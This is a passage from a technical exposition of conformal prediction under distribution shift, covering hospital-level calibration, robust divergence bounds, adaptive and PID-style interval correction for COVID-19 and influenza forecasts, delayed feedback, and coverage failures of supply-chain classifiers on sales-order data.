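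Data from a thousand patients at one hospital show how scores vary within that hospital, but not between hospitals. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives a method for predicting a case from a group that has contributed no data. The method requires *hierarchical exchangeability*, which here means that the hospitals are exchangeable with one another and so are the cases within each hospital.

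With K calibration hospitals, the method gives each hospital a total weight of 1/(K+1) and divides this equally among its cases. The new hospital gets the remaining 1/(K+1), and the method treats the new case's score as infinite. The threshold is the weighted 90% quantile of the scores. Since the new hospital is equally likely to be any of the K+1, and the new case equally likely to be any case within it, the new score lies at or below that quantile with probability at least 90%.

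The K known hospitals have K/(K+1) of the weight, which must be at least 90% for the threshold to be finite. Eight hospitals have 8/9, or 88.9%, so the method returns every possible label. Nine have exactly 90%, but the threshold is then the largest score from any patient at the nine hospitals. With 19 hospitals, the threshold is roughly the 95th percentile of the scores when hospitals are weighted equally, and with 99 it is close to the 91st. Adding patients at each hospital doesn't change these numbers. CAMELYON17 has five hospitals, so it can't support a 90% guarantee for a sixth, and the prostate study used calibration slides from a single laboratory.

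The guarantee is also an average over possible new hospitals, so it still holds if nine hospitals in ten have 97% coverage and the tenth has 27%.

In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) show how pooling can hide such differences. They predicted deaths in intensive care at 82 American hospitals and calibrated patients separately according to whether the hospital had recorded a particular measurement. In the pooled data, this reduced the largest coverage error among the patient groups for all three of their models. When they evaluated each hospital separately, the error fell by less for two of the models and rose for the third. Part of the reason is that, in the pooled results, too much coverage at one hospital cancels too little at another. Calibrating separately by outcome, as one would for label shift, barely changed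 the errors between these patient groups.

A hospital may be able to label a few of its own slides. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites 2025 work by Dobriban and Yu that extends the theory to groups with some known outcomes, so that predictions can draw on both the local cases and those from other hospitals.

### Preparing for the worst case

If a hospital has no local labels and doesn't know the kind of shift, it can make its prediction sets larger in advance. Suppose the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of scores is at most ρ. Then, by definition, the probability that a score is at or below any given threshold changes by at most ρ. If ρ is 0.05, a threshold with 95% coverage at the old hospital has at least 90% coverage at the new one. Calibrating at 1−α+ρ therefore guarantees coverage of at least 1−α at the new hospital.

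| Assumed shift ρ | Calibration level for a 90% target | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.099 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.10 | 100% | no number is enough |

Once ρ reaches α, the calibration level is 100% and every set must contain every label, because a shift that large could give 10% of the new slides scores higher than any seen before. A hospital with a 99.9% target, like the one in the prostate study, could allow only for a shift of less than 0.001.

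Total variation overstates how much this shift affects coverage. When prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of cases is 0.2. An analyst who set ρ to 0.2 would have to return both labels for every slide, although the shift lowers coverage by only 4 points and class-wise calibration corrects the loss.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use other measures, called f-divergences, which depend on how much more or less likely each case becomes. One of them, the χ² divergence, is the average over old cases of (r − 1)², where r is the new probability of a case divided by its old probability. If the divergence is at most δ, a threshold with coverage β at the old hospital has at least

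β − √(δβ(1−β))

at the new one. For the rise in prevalence, r is 0.78 for benign slides and 3 for cancers, so δ is about 0.44. To guarantee 90%, the user calibrates at 98.4%, which leaves a finite threshold. The method can do this because a finite χ² divergence rules out scores that were impossible at the old hospital. A new scanner may produce exactly such scores.

The user can also allow for small changes and rare large ones separately. Suppose a new scanner raises scores by at most ε, except for a share ρ that it changes in an unknown way. The user can take the threshold for 1−α+ρ and add ε to it. A small change that affects every slide then widens the sets only slightly, but the user has to choose two numbers instead of one.

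A developer can't estimate these numbers from the old hospital's labelled slides, because the slides contain no information about equipment elsewhere. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate a plausible amount of shift, which they describe as well motivated but heuristic. A developer with data from several hospitals could measure how much the hospitals differ and use the largest difference as ρ. The guarantee would then not hold at any hospital that differs more.

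## US COVID-19 forecasts and intervals corrected after each outcome

Someone who forecasts next week's COVID-19 cases each week learns the actual count a week later, whereas a hospital with a new scanner has no labelled slides from it until a pathologist examines some. The forecaster can therefore count how often the intervals miss and widen or narrow the next one accordingly, without knowing what kind of shift has occurred.

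### Case forecasts during three waves

In August 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began posting forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases. The forecasts came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from universities, companies and government laboratories. The Hub combined these into an ensemble by taking the median of the teams' values at each quantile. Most of the intervals were not conformal, so the rank argument did not apply to them, but a team that set the width of its intervals from past data still needed the coming weeks to resemble past ones.

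Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams for one to four weeks ahead, about 97% of them for single counties. The 95% intervals covered less than half of the outcomes while cases were growing in the winter of 2020, in the Delta wave of 2021 and at the start of the Omicron wave. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals missed the count in more than half of the states and territories. In the last case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, most places had counts outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

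Over the whole period, only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county scales. Coverage for some other teams was as low as 23%. The successful team combined three machine-learning models and reset their weights by hand every week based on how each had done the week before, which is an informal way of correcting after each outcome. But it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its record doesn't include the Delta and Omicron waves. Lopez and colleagues could not determine whether the weekly reweighting or something else explained its results.

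Most teams predicted too few cases while counts were rising and too many while they were falling. The Hub's baseline repeated the latest count and based its intervals on the past errors of such forecasts. It beat most teams in both phases only because its intervals were wider. Case counts are also hard to predict because they are an early signal of an epidemic. Deaths are easier to predict because a rise in cases usually comes first.

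The 9.7 million forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests. Cases rose together in neighbouring counties, and the intervals often missed for several weeks in a row, so the forecasts cover only a few large waves. They leave little doubt that the intervals failed in those waves, but they are not enough to predict precisely how often intervals will fail in the next one.

### Influenza and an English winter

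The failures were not peculiar to a new virus. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, examined forecasts of weekly influenza hospital admissions that teams submitted to a similar CDC project. The ensemble's 95% intervals had the following coverage across states and territories:

| Season and horizon | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst week |
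|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, one week ahead | 89% | 75% |
| 2021–22, four weeks ahead | 83% | 62% |
| 2022–23, one week ahead | 86% | 29% |
| 2022–23, four weeks ahead | 78% | 15% |

The two seasons' averages differ by only a few points, but their worst weeks differ much more. Influenza arrived unusually early in the autumn of 2022, and weekly admissions climbed to 26,600 by early December. During the rise and peak, only one model had coverage above 80%. It was based on human judgement and had too few forecasts to be included in the full evaluation. Modelers also had little past data to work with, because US hospitals did not have to report these admissions until February 2022.

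The baseline in this project is the method most similar to the conformal intervals in the earlier cases, because it sets the width of its intervals from past week-to-week changes. In 2022–23, its 95% intervals covered 79% of outcomes one week ahead and 70% four weeks ahead. The intervals were too narrow because later changes tended to be larger than the past changes used to set them.

In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results for the UK Health Security Agency's forecasts of daily hospital admissions up to 14 days ahead. The agency's 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes for both influenza and COVID-19.

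But that winter was an easier test, because COVID-19 admissions were nearly flat and the longest horizon was half that of the US projects. Influenza coverage still dipped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected. The agency also made no forecasts over the Christmas break, when influenza peaked. The models performed poorly when Kennedy and colleagues later reran them for those weeks.

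### Adjusting the level after a hit or a miss

Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès also tried on election counties, treats the level of the interval as a setting to adjust. At step t, the user computes an ordinary conformal interval with a target of 1−α_t instead of 1−α. Once the outcome arrives, err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and the next level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

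where γ is a step size that the user chooses.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and a starting level of 0.10, a miss lowers the level to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, so the next interval has a target coverage of 94.5%. A hit raises the level to 0.105, for a target of 89.5%. A miss moves the level nine times as far as a hit, so the changes cancel when there are nine hits for every miss.

Three misses in a row lower the level from 0.10 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. A negative level means a coverage target above 100%, so the method returns the whole number line as its interval. That interval can't miss, so the level rises by 0.005 at each step and stays negative for seven steps. A weekly forecast would have no usable interval for seven weeks, most likely in the middle of a wave.

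With a short history, two misses can lower the level enough to make the next interval infinite. Under the usual rank rule, a finite interval at a level of 0.010 requires at least 99 past scores, which take a weekly forecaster almost two years to collect.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* tests the method on daily stock-market volatility, with a step size of 0.005 and a 90% coverage target. A fixed level failed badly for some stocks, such as Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over each two-year window stayed within the range expected if misses were independent and had probability 10%. The paper shows four of the 12 stocks examined, selected because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12. A two-year window contains about 500 trading days, so coverage can be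 good over the window but poor for a month within it.

A large step size γ reacts quickly but makes the intervals swing between too narrow and too wide, while a very small one leaves the level nearly fixed. In a theoretical model where the environment changes at random, Gibbs and Candès find that the best γ grows with the square root of how much the ideal level moves per step. A forecaster doesn't know that amount in advance.

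### Quantile tracking and the long-run bound

The same idea works directly on the threshold q, the largest score the interval accepts. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, call this quantile tracking:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

A miss raises the threshold by η(1−α), and a hit lowers it by ηα. This rule is gradient descent on the quantile loss, which is 1−α times the amount by which a score exceeds the threshold, or α times the amount by which it falls short. The 1−α quantile of the scores minimises the average loss.

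Quantile tracking has a guarantee that doesn't require exchangeability or any other probabilistic assumption. It assumes that every score lies between −b and b and that tracking starts at q₁ = 0.

1. Add up the updates. After T steps, q_{T+1} equals η times the sum of (err_t − α), which is η × (number of misses − αT).
2. If the threshold is at b or above, the next interval must contain the outcome, because no score exceeds b. The threshold then falls. It can therefore pass b only by a single step from below, and never exceeds b + η.
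3. If the threshold is below −b, the next interval must miss, and the threshold rises. It therefore never falls below −(b + η).
4. Combining these, the number of misses differs from αT by at most (b + η)/η.
5. Divide by T. The miss rate differs from α by at most (b + η)/(ηT).

For b = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound is 1.1/10 = 0.11 after 100 steps and 1.1/100 = 0.011 after 1,000. With a 90% target, coverage is therefore at least 79% over the first 100 outcomes and at least 88.9% over the first 1,000, though 1,000 weekly outcomes take about 19 years to collect. These guarantees hold whether the outcomes come from an epidemic, a market or an opponent who chooses each one to make the intervals miss.

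The bound in step 4 allows up to 11 more misses than expected, whatever the value of T, and these can occur in consecutive weeks. If the scores are absolute errors between 0 and 1, the same argument limits the excess to 11 in any stretch of the series. The bound therefore allows every interval to miss during a ten-week wave, which would give ten misses instead of the expected one, an excess of nine.

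A larger η makes the bound smaller but also moves the threshold further after each miss, so a smaller bound alone doesn't justify a larger η. At η = 1, the bound after 100 steps is only 2 points, but each miss moves the threshold by 0.9, almost the full range of the absolute errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest score in a recent window, which keeps it in proportion to the errors and doesn't require the user to know b.

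Adaptive conformal inference is a special case of quantile tracking. It replaces each score with its rank among past scores, scaled to between 0 and 1, and tracks a quantile of those ranks. Because the ranks are bounded, the long-run guarantee holds for any scores. With the α and γ of the worked example, the miss rate is guaranteed to be within 19 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.9 points after 1,000. With γ = 0.005, it is guaranteed only to be within 18 points after 1,000 steps.

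Using ranks can produce infinite intervals, because no finite threshold corresponds to a level below zero. When Angelopoulos and colleagues raised the step sizes of both methods on Amazon's share price, both kept coverage close to 90%, but adaptive conformal inference often did so with infinite intervals. Clipping the level to a permitted range prevents them, but the proof of the coverage bound then fails, because the method can no longer guarantee that the interval contains the outcome after too many misses. Opoku and Banahene give a constant series for which the two-sided version of the bound fails under clipping.

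### The integral and forecasting terms

Engineers control processes such as heating with a PID controller, whose correction has three parts: one proportional to the current error, one based on the accumulated error (the integral) and one based on its trend (the derivative). Conformal PID control applies this design to the threshold:

q_{t+1} = ĝ_t + η(err_t − α) + r_t( Σ_{i≤t} (err_i − α) ).

The middle term adjusts for the latest hit or miss. Quantile tracking alone sets ĝ_t = q_t and omits the last term.

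The last term is a function, r_t, of the total number of excess misses so far. It changes little while that total is small, but grows steeply as the total approaches a limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tangent function, which reaches infinity at a finite point, so a large enough excess of misses or hits forces the opposite result. The limit may increase with time as long as it grows more slowly than t, so the excess divided by t still shrinks to zero. The guarantee then holds even if the scores have no upper bound.

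Because this term counts errors from the beginning, it becomes a poor guide late in a long series. Years of slight overcoverage can offset a recent run of misses and leave the total near zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues think this partly explains why coverage swung more widely towards the end of their test on Google's share price. They suggest counting only the errors in a recent window.

The term ĝ_t replaces the derivative and comes from a second model, the *scorecaster*, which predicts a high quantile of the next score. The scorecaster can widen the interval before a miss, whereas the other two terms react only after one. It can also use data that the original forecaster did not use.

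The main theorem in the PID paper guarantees coverage even with a useless scorecaster. Subtracting the scorecaster's prediction from both the score and the threshold turns the procedure into error integration on the differences, to which the same proof applies. The intervals may still be worse, since predictions of pure noise make them wider and less stable. Li and Rodríguez (2025) left the scorecaster out of their comparison in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, giving the mistaken reason that it breaks the coverage guarantee.

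The benefit is clearest when the original model's errors follow a pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues forecast electricity demand in New South Wales with a neural network retrained only once a day, and gave the scorecaster a daily cycle to use. Adaptive conformal inference and conformal PID control both covered 90% of outcomes, but their median interval widths were 0.43 and 0.18, respectively, with demand scaled from 0 to 1. At least a tenth of the adaptive method's intervals were infinite.

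### Deaths in California

The test used the Forecast Hub ensemble's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, made four weeks ahead with 80% intervals. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble repeatedly predicted too few deaths. Its intervals missed eight outcomes in ten weeks, compared with three when conformal PID control was applied.

| | Ensemble | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in the ten-week stretch | 20% | 70% |
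| Coverage from late 2020 to late 2022 | 82% | 86% |
| Longest run of misses | 6 | 2 |
| Average width, in deaths | 625 | 858 |

The correction needed data from other states. With a four-week horizon, the newest error available always belongs to a forecast made four weeks earlier, so a method based only on whether California's past intervals had contained the outcome would have reacted slowly. The scorecaster received the three latest forecast errors, case counts and death counts from all 50 states. Most states went through the wave at about the same time, but the models in the ensemble mostly didn't use the connections between states. The scorecaster could use the ensemble's errors in other states to predict that its forecasts for California were likely to be too low.

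Before correction, the ensemble's intervals covered 82% of outcomes over the full two years, against a target of 80%. This long-run average didn't show the failure in the winter wave. The correction raised average coverage further above the target and made the intervals 37% wider. Part of the improvement during the wave may therefore come from wider intervals overall rather than from anticipating the wave, and the published figures don't separate the two.

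Ten weeks is also a small sample, and this period stands out because the ensemble failed during it. Angelopoulos and colleagues report similar improvements in New York and Texas, but those states went through the same wave. The scorecaster could also use case counts as an early signal of deaths, while no comparable signal exists for the case forecasts that the CDC withdrew. The experiment is good evidence that errors in one state can help correct forecasts for another, but it doesn't establish that the same method would have worked for the case forecasts.

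### What a long-run average permits

The trivial method described earlier, which returns the whole number line 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise, has a long-run coverage of exactly 90%. The problem shows up in the coverage gap at each step, which Liang and colleagues measure. The gap is 10 points when the method returns the whole line and 90 points when it returns the empty set, so the average gap is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 points.

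Adaptive methods in ordinary use can have a milder form of this problem. Opoku and Banahene ran adaptive conformal inference on hourly electricity demand and temperature with a 90% target. Overall coverage was close to 90%, but the method used a single level for all hours, so coverage that was too high at some hours offset coverage that was too low at others. Coverage at a given hour of the day differed from 90% by an average of 1.4 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the data and the forecasting model, compared with about 1 point expected from chance alone. Giving more weight to past errors from similar hours reduced the difference in three of the four settings.

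Researchers have answered the objection with guarantees on *regret*, which is how much worse a method does than a benchmark. One version compares a method's total quantile loss with that of the best fixed threshold. Alternating between empty and infinite sets does badly by this measure, because an infinite threshold has infinite loss. Liang and colleagues object that one fixed threshold for the whole series is a poor benchmark when the distribution drifts. They use a gap measured at each step, and if the sum of these gaps grows more slowly than T, long-run coverage must also approach the target. But their guarantee requires independent data, and successive weeks of an epidemic are not independent.

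### How fast the intervals recover

An adaptive method widens its intervals only after outcomes fall outside them, so its intervals are least reliable in the first weeks of a wave. The earlier example, in which the spread of normal errors doubles and coverage falls from 90% to 59%, illustrates the delay. If the calibration scores all come from before the change, the level must fall from 0.10 to 0.01 to bring coverage back to 80%. If the level follows its average path, this takes about nine steps with γ = 0.05, or two months of weekly forecasts, and about 86 steps with γ = 0.005, or more than a year and a half.

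In practice, noisy new errors also enter the calibration set and help coverage recover faster, particularly if recent errors get more weight. But a step size small enough for quiet years adjusts the intervals too slowly during a wave, while a larger one makes them fluctuate when little is changing.

Several methods therefore choose the step size from the data. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run the adaptive method with several step sizes in parallel and give more weight to those with lower recent losses. Their regret guarantee applies to every period of a chosen length, which partly addresses the objection to a single fixed benchmark. But the method must incur some losses before it can shift weight to a larger step size.

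A method can adjust before its intervals fail only if it has an early signal, such as the other states' errors in the California experiment. Li and Rodríguez tested a similar source of information on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2021–22 season. They trained a neural network to set the thresholds, using data from other regions and only the ten weeks before the season from the target region. Its average calibration error soon fell below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the competing methods' errors were still high in week ten. Other regions provide no early signal if they all enter a wave in the same week.

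### Outcomes that arrive late

The basic update assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast. A four-week-ahead forecast breaks this assumption, because three newer forecasts are already out when its outcome arrives. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the update

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where τ is the delay. It splits the forecasts into τ separate sequences. With τ = 4, the forecasts for weeks 1, 5, 9 and 13 share one level, those for weeks 2, 6, 10 and 14 share another, and so on. Within each sequence, the method is ordinary adaptive conformal inference, so the old proof applies to each, and adding the sequences together gives a bound τ times as large. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the limit after 1,000 steps rises from 1.9 points to 7.6.

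The recovery time also quadruples. The nine steps in the calculation above take about 34 weeks, longer than most waves. In a ten-week wave, each level would receive at most three corrections.

For a single step, El Halabi and Brandt derive a second bound from a model with a hidden, changing environment. It depends on how far the ideal level moves between the forecast and its outcome, and on a term that grows with γ. A long delay therefore does little harm if conditions change slowly. They compare the delay with the memory of the errors, defined for a first-order autoregression as the time it takes the correlation to fall to 0.37. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.95, the memory is about 20 steps, and errors four steps apart still have a correlation of 0.81. At 0.6, the memory is two steps and the correlation after four steps is only 0.13, so the late outcome is a poor guide to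 present conditions.

In tests on simulated errors rather than real forecasts, the ratio of delay to memory explained performance well when the errors were autoregressive. It explained performance less well when the errors alternated between calm and turbulent periods, which is closer to what happens in an epidemic.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also handles delays by running separate copies of a method in turn. If the delay is at most n steps, each of n copies sees T/n of the data. The regret bound for a single copy run over T steps grows like T^(2/3), so the total for n copies grows like n^(1/3)T^(2/3). A maximum delay of four steps therefore raises the bound by about 59%. The user must know the longest possible delay.

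The alternative is to keep one level and update it whenever an outcome arrives. Tu proves that the sum behind the long-run bound still holds, but the level can overshoot. If the level has just reached zero while four forecasts with finite intervals have outcomes pending, and all four miss, the level falls to −0.18 with the same α and γ. Returning to zero then takes 36 hits, which means 36 weeks of infinite intervals. Separate sequences avoid this overshoot because each has only one outcome pending, but outcomes in one sequence don't update the others, even when a wave affects them all.

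Some outcomes never arrive, or arrive when the system no longer has a record of the forecast. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems that can track only a limited number of pending outcomes. A public health agency can easily track four weeks of them, but the limit could matter for a service that makes millions of predictions a day. Agencies also revise epidemic counts after publication, so an interval that contained the original count may miss the revised one. Revisions were a minor problem for influenza admissions. Mathis and colleagues found that 83% of the revisions to state and territory counts in 2022–23 changed them by fewer than ten admissions.

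### Several intervals at once

The CDC asks forecasters for intervals at several levels, and correcting each level separately can make a lower-level interval wider than a higher-level one. Suppose quantile tracking with η = 0.1 has a threshold of 1.00 for the 80% interval and 1.05 for the 95% interval, and the next score is 1.02. The 80% interval misses the outcome, so its threshold rises to 1.08, while the 95% interval covers it and its threshold falls to 1.045, which leaves the 80% interval wider than the 95% one.

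The CDC does not accept forecasts whose intervals cross in this way. When Li and Rodríguez applied conformal PID control to influenza, without the scorecaster, none of the forecasts had a consistent set of intervals. Sorting the thresholds makes any forecast acceptable, but it changes intervals that the method had adjusted individually. After sorting, adaptive conformal inference was often better calibrated than PID control, even though PID control had adapted faster. Li and Rodríguez train their own network to keep the intervals in order. It was the best calibrated method on the influenza and COVID-19 data, but it produced wider intervals than competing methods on a few datasets and can be sensitive to its settings.

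## Supply-chain classifiers through the same shock

The pandemic that made the case forecasts fail also changed what companies bought and shipped. Lee (2026) followed eight classifiers through this period in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*. All eight had the same company, learning method and dates, but their coverage fell by anywhere from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points.

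### Eight fields of a sales order

The data come from *SALT* (Klein, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a release of 500,908 sales orders that one anonymous company processed in its business software between January 2018 and December 2020. Each task is to predict a field that an employee would otherwise fill in, such as the payment terms or the plant that supplies the goods.

Lee trained the classifiers on orders from before February 2020 using LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program. It builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Lee used half of the orders from February to July 2020 for calibration and the other half for a first check of coverage, then tested on later orders. The target coverage was 90%, and Lee repeated the whole procedure 50 times with different random seeds.

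| Field to predict | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July | Coverage afterwards | Loss in points | Importance held by top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms, order line | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
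| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms, whole order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

An unlucky calibration set can't explain the large losses, because even the smallest set had 35,737 orders. The sales-office task was very unlikely to fail, since two offices account for 99% of the data.

Coverage varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. For the shipping condition, the confidence interval in the paper implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between runs. Half of the sales-group models covered 0.5% of outcomes or less, while half of the shipping-point models covered 89.9% or more. All the runs for a task used the same training orders, so a company that deploys a single model may get a very different result from the average.

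Lee also ran the procedure on quieter years, training on 2018, calibrating in the first half of 2019 and testing in the second. No task lost more than 2.0 points. The comparison isn't exact because the training period was shorter, but it makes the ordinary passage of time an unlikely cause.

### Confident models and empty sets

The study used *adaptive prediction sets*, which score each label by adding its own probability to the probabilities of all the labels the model ranks above it. If four labels have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, their scores are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00, and with a threshold of 0.90 the prediction set contains the first two.

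In the three tasks with the largest losses, the models became more confident after July. The entropy of their predictions fell, meaning that they spread probability less widely over the labels. The average score of the true shipping condition rose from 0.54 to 0.98, and Lee concludes that the models had become confidently wrong. Someone who monitored only the models' uncertainty would have thought they were improving.

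Becoming more confident in the right label can also sharply reduce coverage, a possible explanation that the paper doesn't discuss. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.98, that label's score is by definition also 0.98. Its score and every other label's score then exceed the threshold of 0.90, so the prediction set is empty and counts as a miss. Some implementations prevent this by always including the top label.

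Two results suggest that this happened at least some of the time. In the sales-office task, where simply guessing the most common office is nearly always right, the average score of the true label was 1.00. In the shipping-condition task, the model's accuracy rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell by 71.6 points. If every set had included the top label, coverage would have been at least as high as accuracy, so accuracy could have been at most 10% before July and 22% after, assuming both figures describe the same runs.

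### Order numbers that never repeat

Lee traces the uneven losses to the features each model relied on. The most important feature in the shipping-condition and sales-group models was the order number, which is unique to each order. Its overlap between the training and test data was 0.02, calculated as the number of values found in both divided by the number found in either. The overlap was 0.58 for the products and customers that mattered most to one of the delivery-terms models.

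A decision tree might learn that orders numbered 310,000 to 320,000 usually have a certain shipping condition, because one large customer was placing many orders at the time. The rule helps with the training data but not with any later order. If that customer returns, a model that relies on the customer's identity can still use what it learned.

However, new order numbers can't be the whole explanation. The numbers from February to July were also missing from the training data, yet coverage of the shipping condition in those months was 93.5%. The calibration data used to set the threshold also had order numbers that weren't in the training data. Order numbers were just as new in the 2019 test, where coverage fell by at most 2.0 points. Something else must have changed after July 2020, and the models' reliance on the order number may have made them more sensitive to it.

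The paper's tables also raise doubts about the data the models received. The list of inputs for the order-level tasks doesn't include the order number. The paper reports that another input, the sales organisation, shared no values between training and test, but elsewhere gives the overlap as 0.61. It also reports no overlap for the organisation division, which has only one value in the data Klein and colleagues describe. An error in encoding the columns could produce these figures and also damage the models. The paper reports no run without the order number, which would have been the most direct test of the explanation.

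### Three tests for a change in inputs

A company can compare new inputs with old ones long before it knows the correct labels. Lee tried three common ways of doing so.

The *population stability index*, a standard tool in credit scoring, compares the share of cases in each category. If category j had share pⱼ in the old data and has share qⱼ in the new, the index is

Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

When one of two categories falls from 80% to 60% and the other rises from 20% to 40%, the population stability index is 0.058 + 0.139, or about 0.20. By convention, values below 0.10 indicate no substantial change and values above 0.25 indicate a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the index becomes infinite when a value occurs in only one of the periods, as every order number does.

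Ba (2026) explains in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that the conventional cut-offs have no statistical basis. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by nm/(n+m), for samples of n and m cases, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories. With ten categories and 200 cases in each period, chance alone pushes the index above 0.10 about 35% of the time. With 80,000 cases in each period, roughly the size of the order-level samples here, a value of 0.0004 is significant at the 5% level. Lee raised the flag at 0.002, a fiftieth of the usual 0.10 cut-off.

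The *kernel two-sample test*, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a function that scores the similarity of each pair of cases, close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) gives the statistic as the average similarity within the old data, plus the average within the new data, minus twice the average between the two. If both samples come from the same distribution, these averages cancel except for chance variation. To see how large a value chance can produce, the user repeatedly shuffles the cases between the samples and recalculates the statistic.

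For the *classifier two-sample test*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give this procedure:

1. Take equally many old and new cases, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier to tell old cases from new.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected if the distributions are the same.

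With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

All three methods detected a shift in all eight tasks. The kernel test gave p-values below 0.002, and the classifier distinguished old cases from new ones with more than 99.9% accuracy. But the rank correlation between the size of the detected shift and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19 (1 means both rank the tasks in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated).

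### Changed inputs and lost coverage

The low correlation is partly due to the design. Five of the tasks predict fields of the whole order from the same list of inputs, and the other three share a list of inputs for order lines. A test that uses only inputs can't distinguish the payment-terms task, which lost 77.1 points, from the sales-office task, which lost 0.1. The eight tasks therefore provide little more than two distinct measurements of input shift, too few to judge how well the detectors rank different shifts. The results do show that the same shift can badly degrade one model and barely affect another.

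*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the coverage gap as the change in the share of scores at or below the threshold. If order numbers change completely but the model ignores them, the classifier test reaches 100% accuracy even though this share stays the same. Under concept shift, coverage can fall while a detector that uses only inputs detects no shift.

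The bounds based on total variation distance don't help either. A classifier that separates two equally large samples with 99.9% accuracy implies a distance of at least 2 × 0.999 − 1 = 0.998 between their distributions. At that distance, the bounds would allow coverage to fall to zero for both the sales office and the payment terms.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested shift detectors on 14 shifts, using models for tabular data. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. A kernel test flagged each of the seven harmful shifts in 68% to 100% of runs, but it also flagged five of the seven harmless ones in every run. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on one of those five. They explain that if the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, accuracy falls only when more cases enter the region where the model makes mistakes, whereas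 a detector also responds to movement elsewhere. Their own detector gave fewer false alarms overall but still flagged several harmless shifts.

Prediction sets can be used to learn more about coverage, even without labels. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) relies on the true label's score lying between the smallest and largest scores of all the candidate labels. An empty set can't contain the true label, so coverage is at most the share of sets that are not empty. If the shipping-condition models failed because their top probabilities exceeded the threshold, the company could have found out by counting empty sets, whether or not the confident answers were right.

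### Feature concentration as a warning sign

Lee proposes a warning sign that is available before deployment. SHAP, a method for explaining predictions, divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features. Averaging the absolute contributions gives each feature an importance φⱼ, and the concentration is the top feature's share of the total:

C = φ₁ / (φ₁ + … + φₚ).

Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between C and the loss of coverage was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.00). Leaving out one task at a time gave correlations between 0.75 and 0.96. The number of possible labels also correlated with the loss, at 0.74, and eight tasks are too few to separate the two explanations. Lee compared five measures of concentration, and only the share of the top feature had a significant correlation. Its p-value was 0.05 after correction for the five comparisons.

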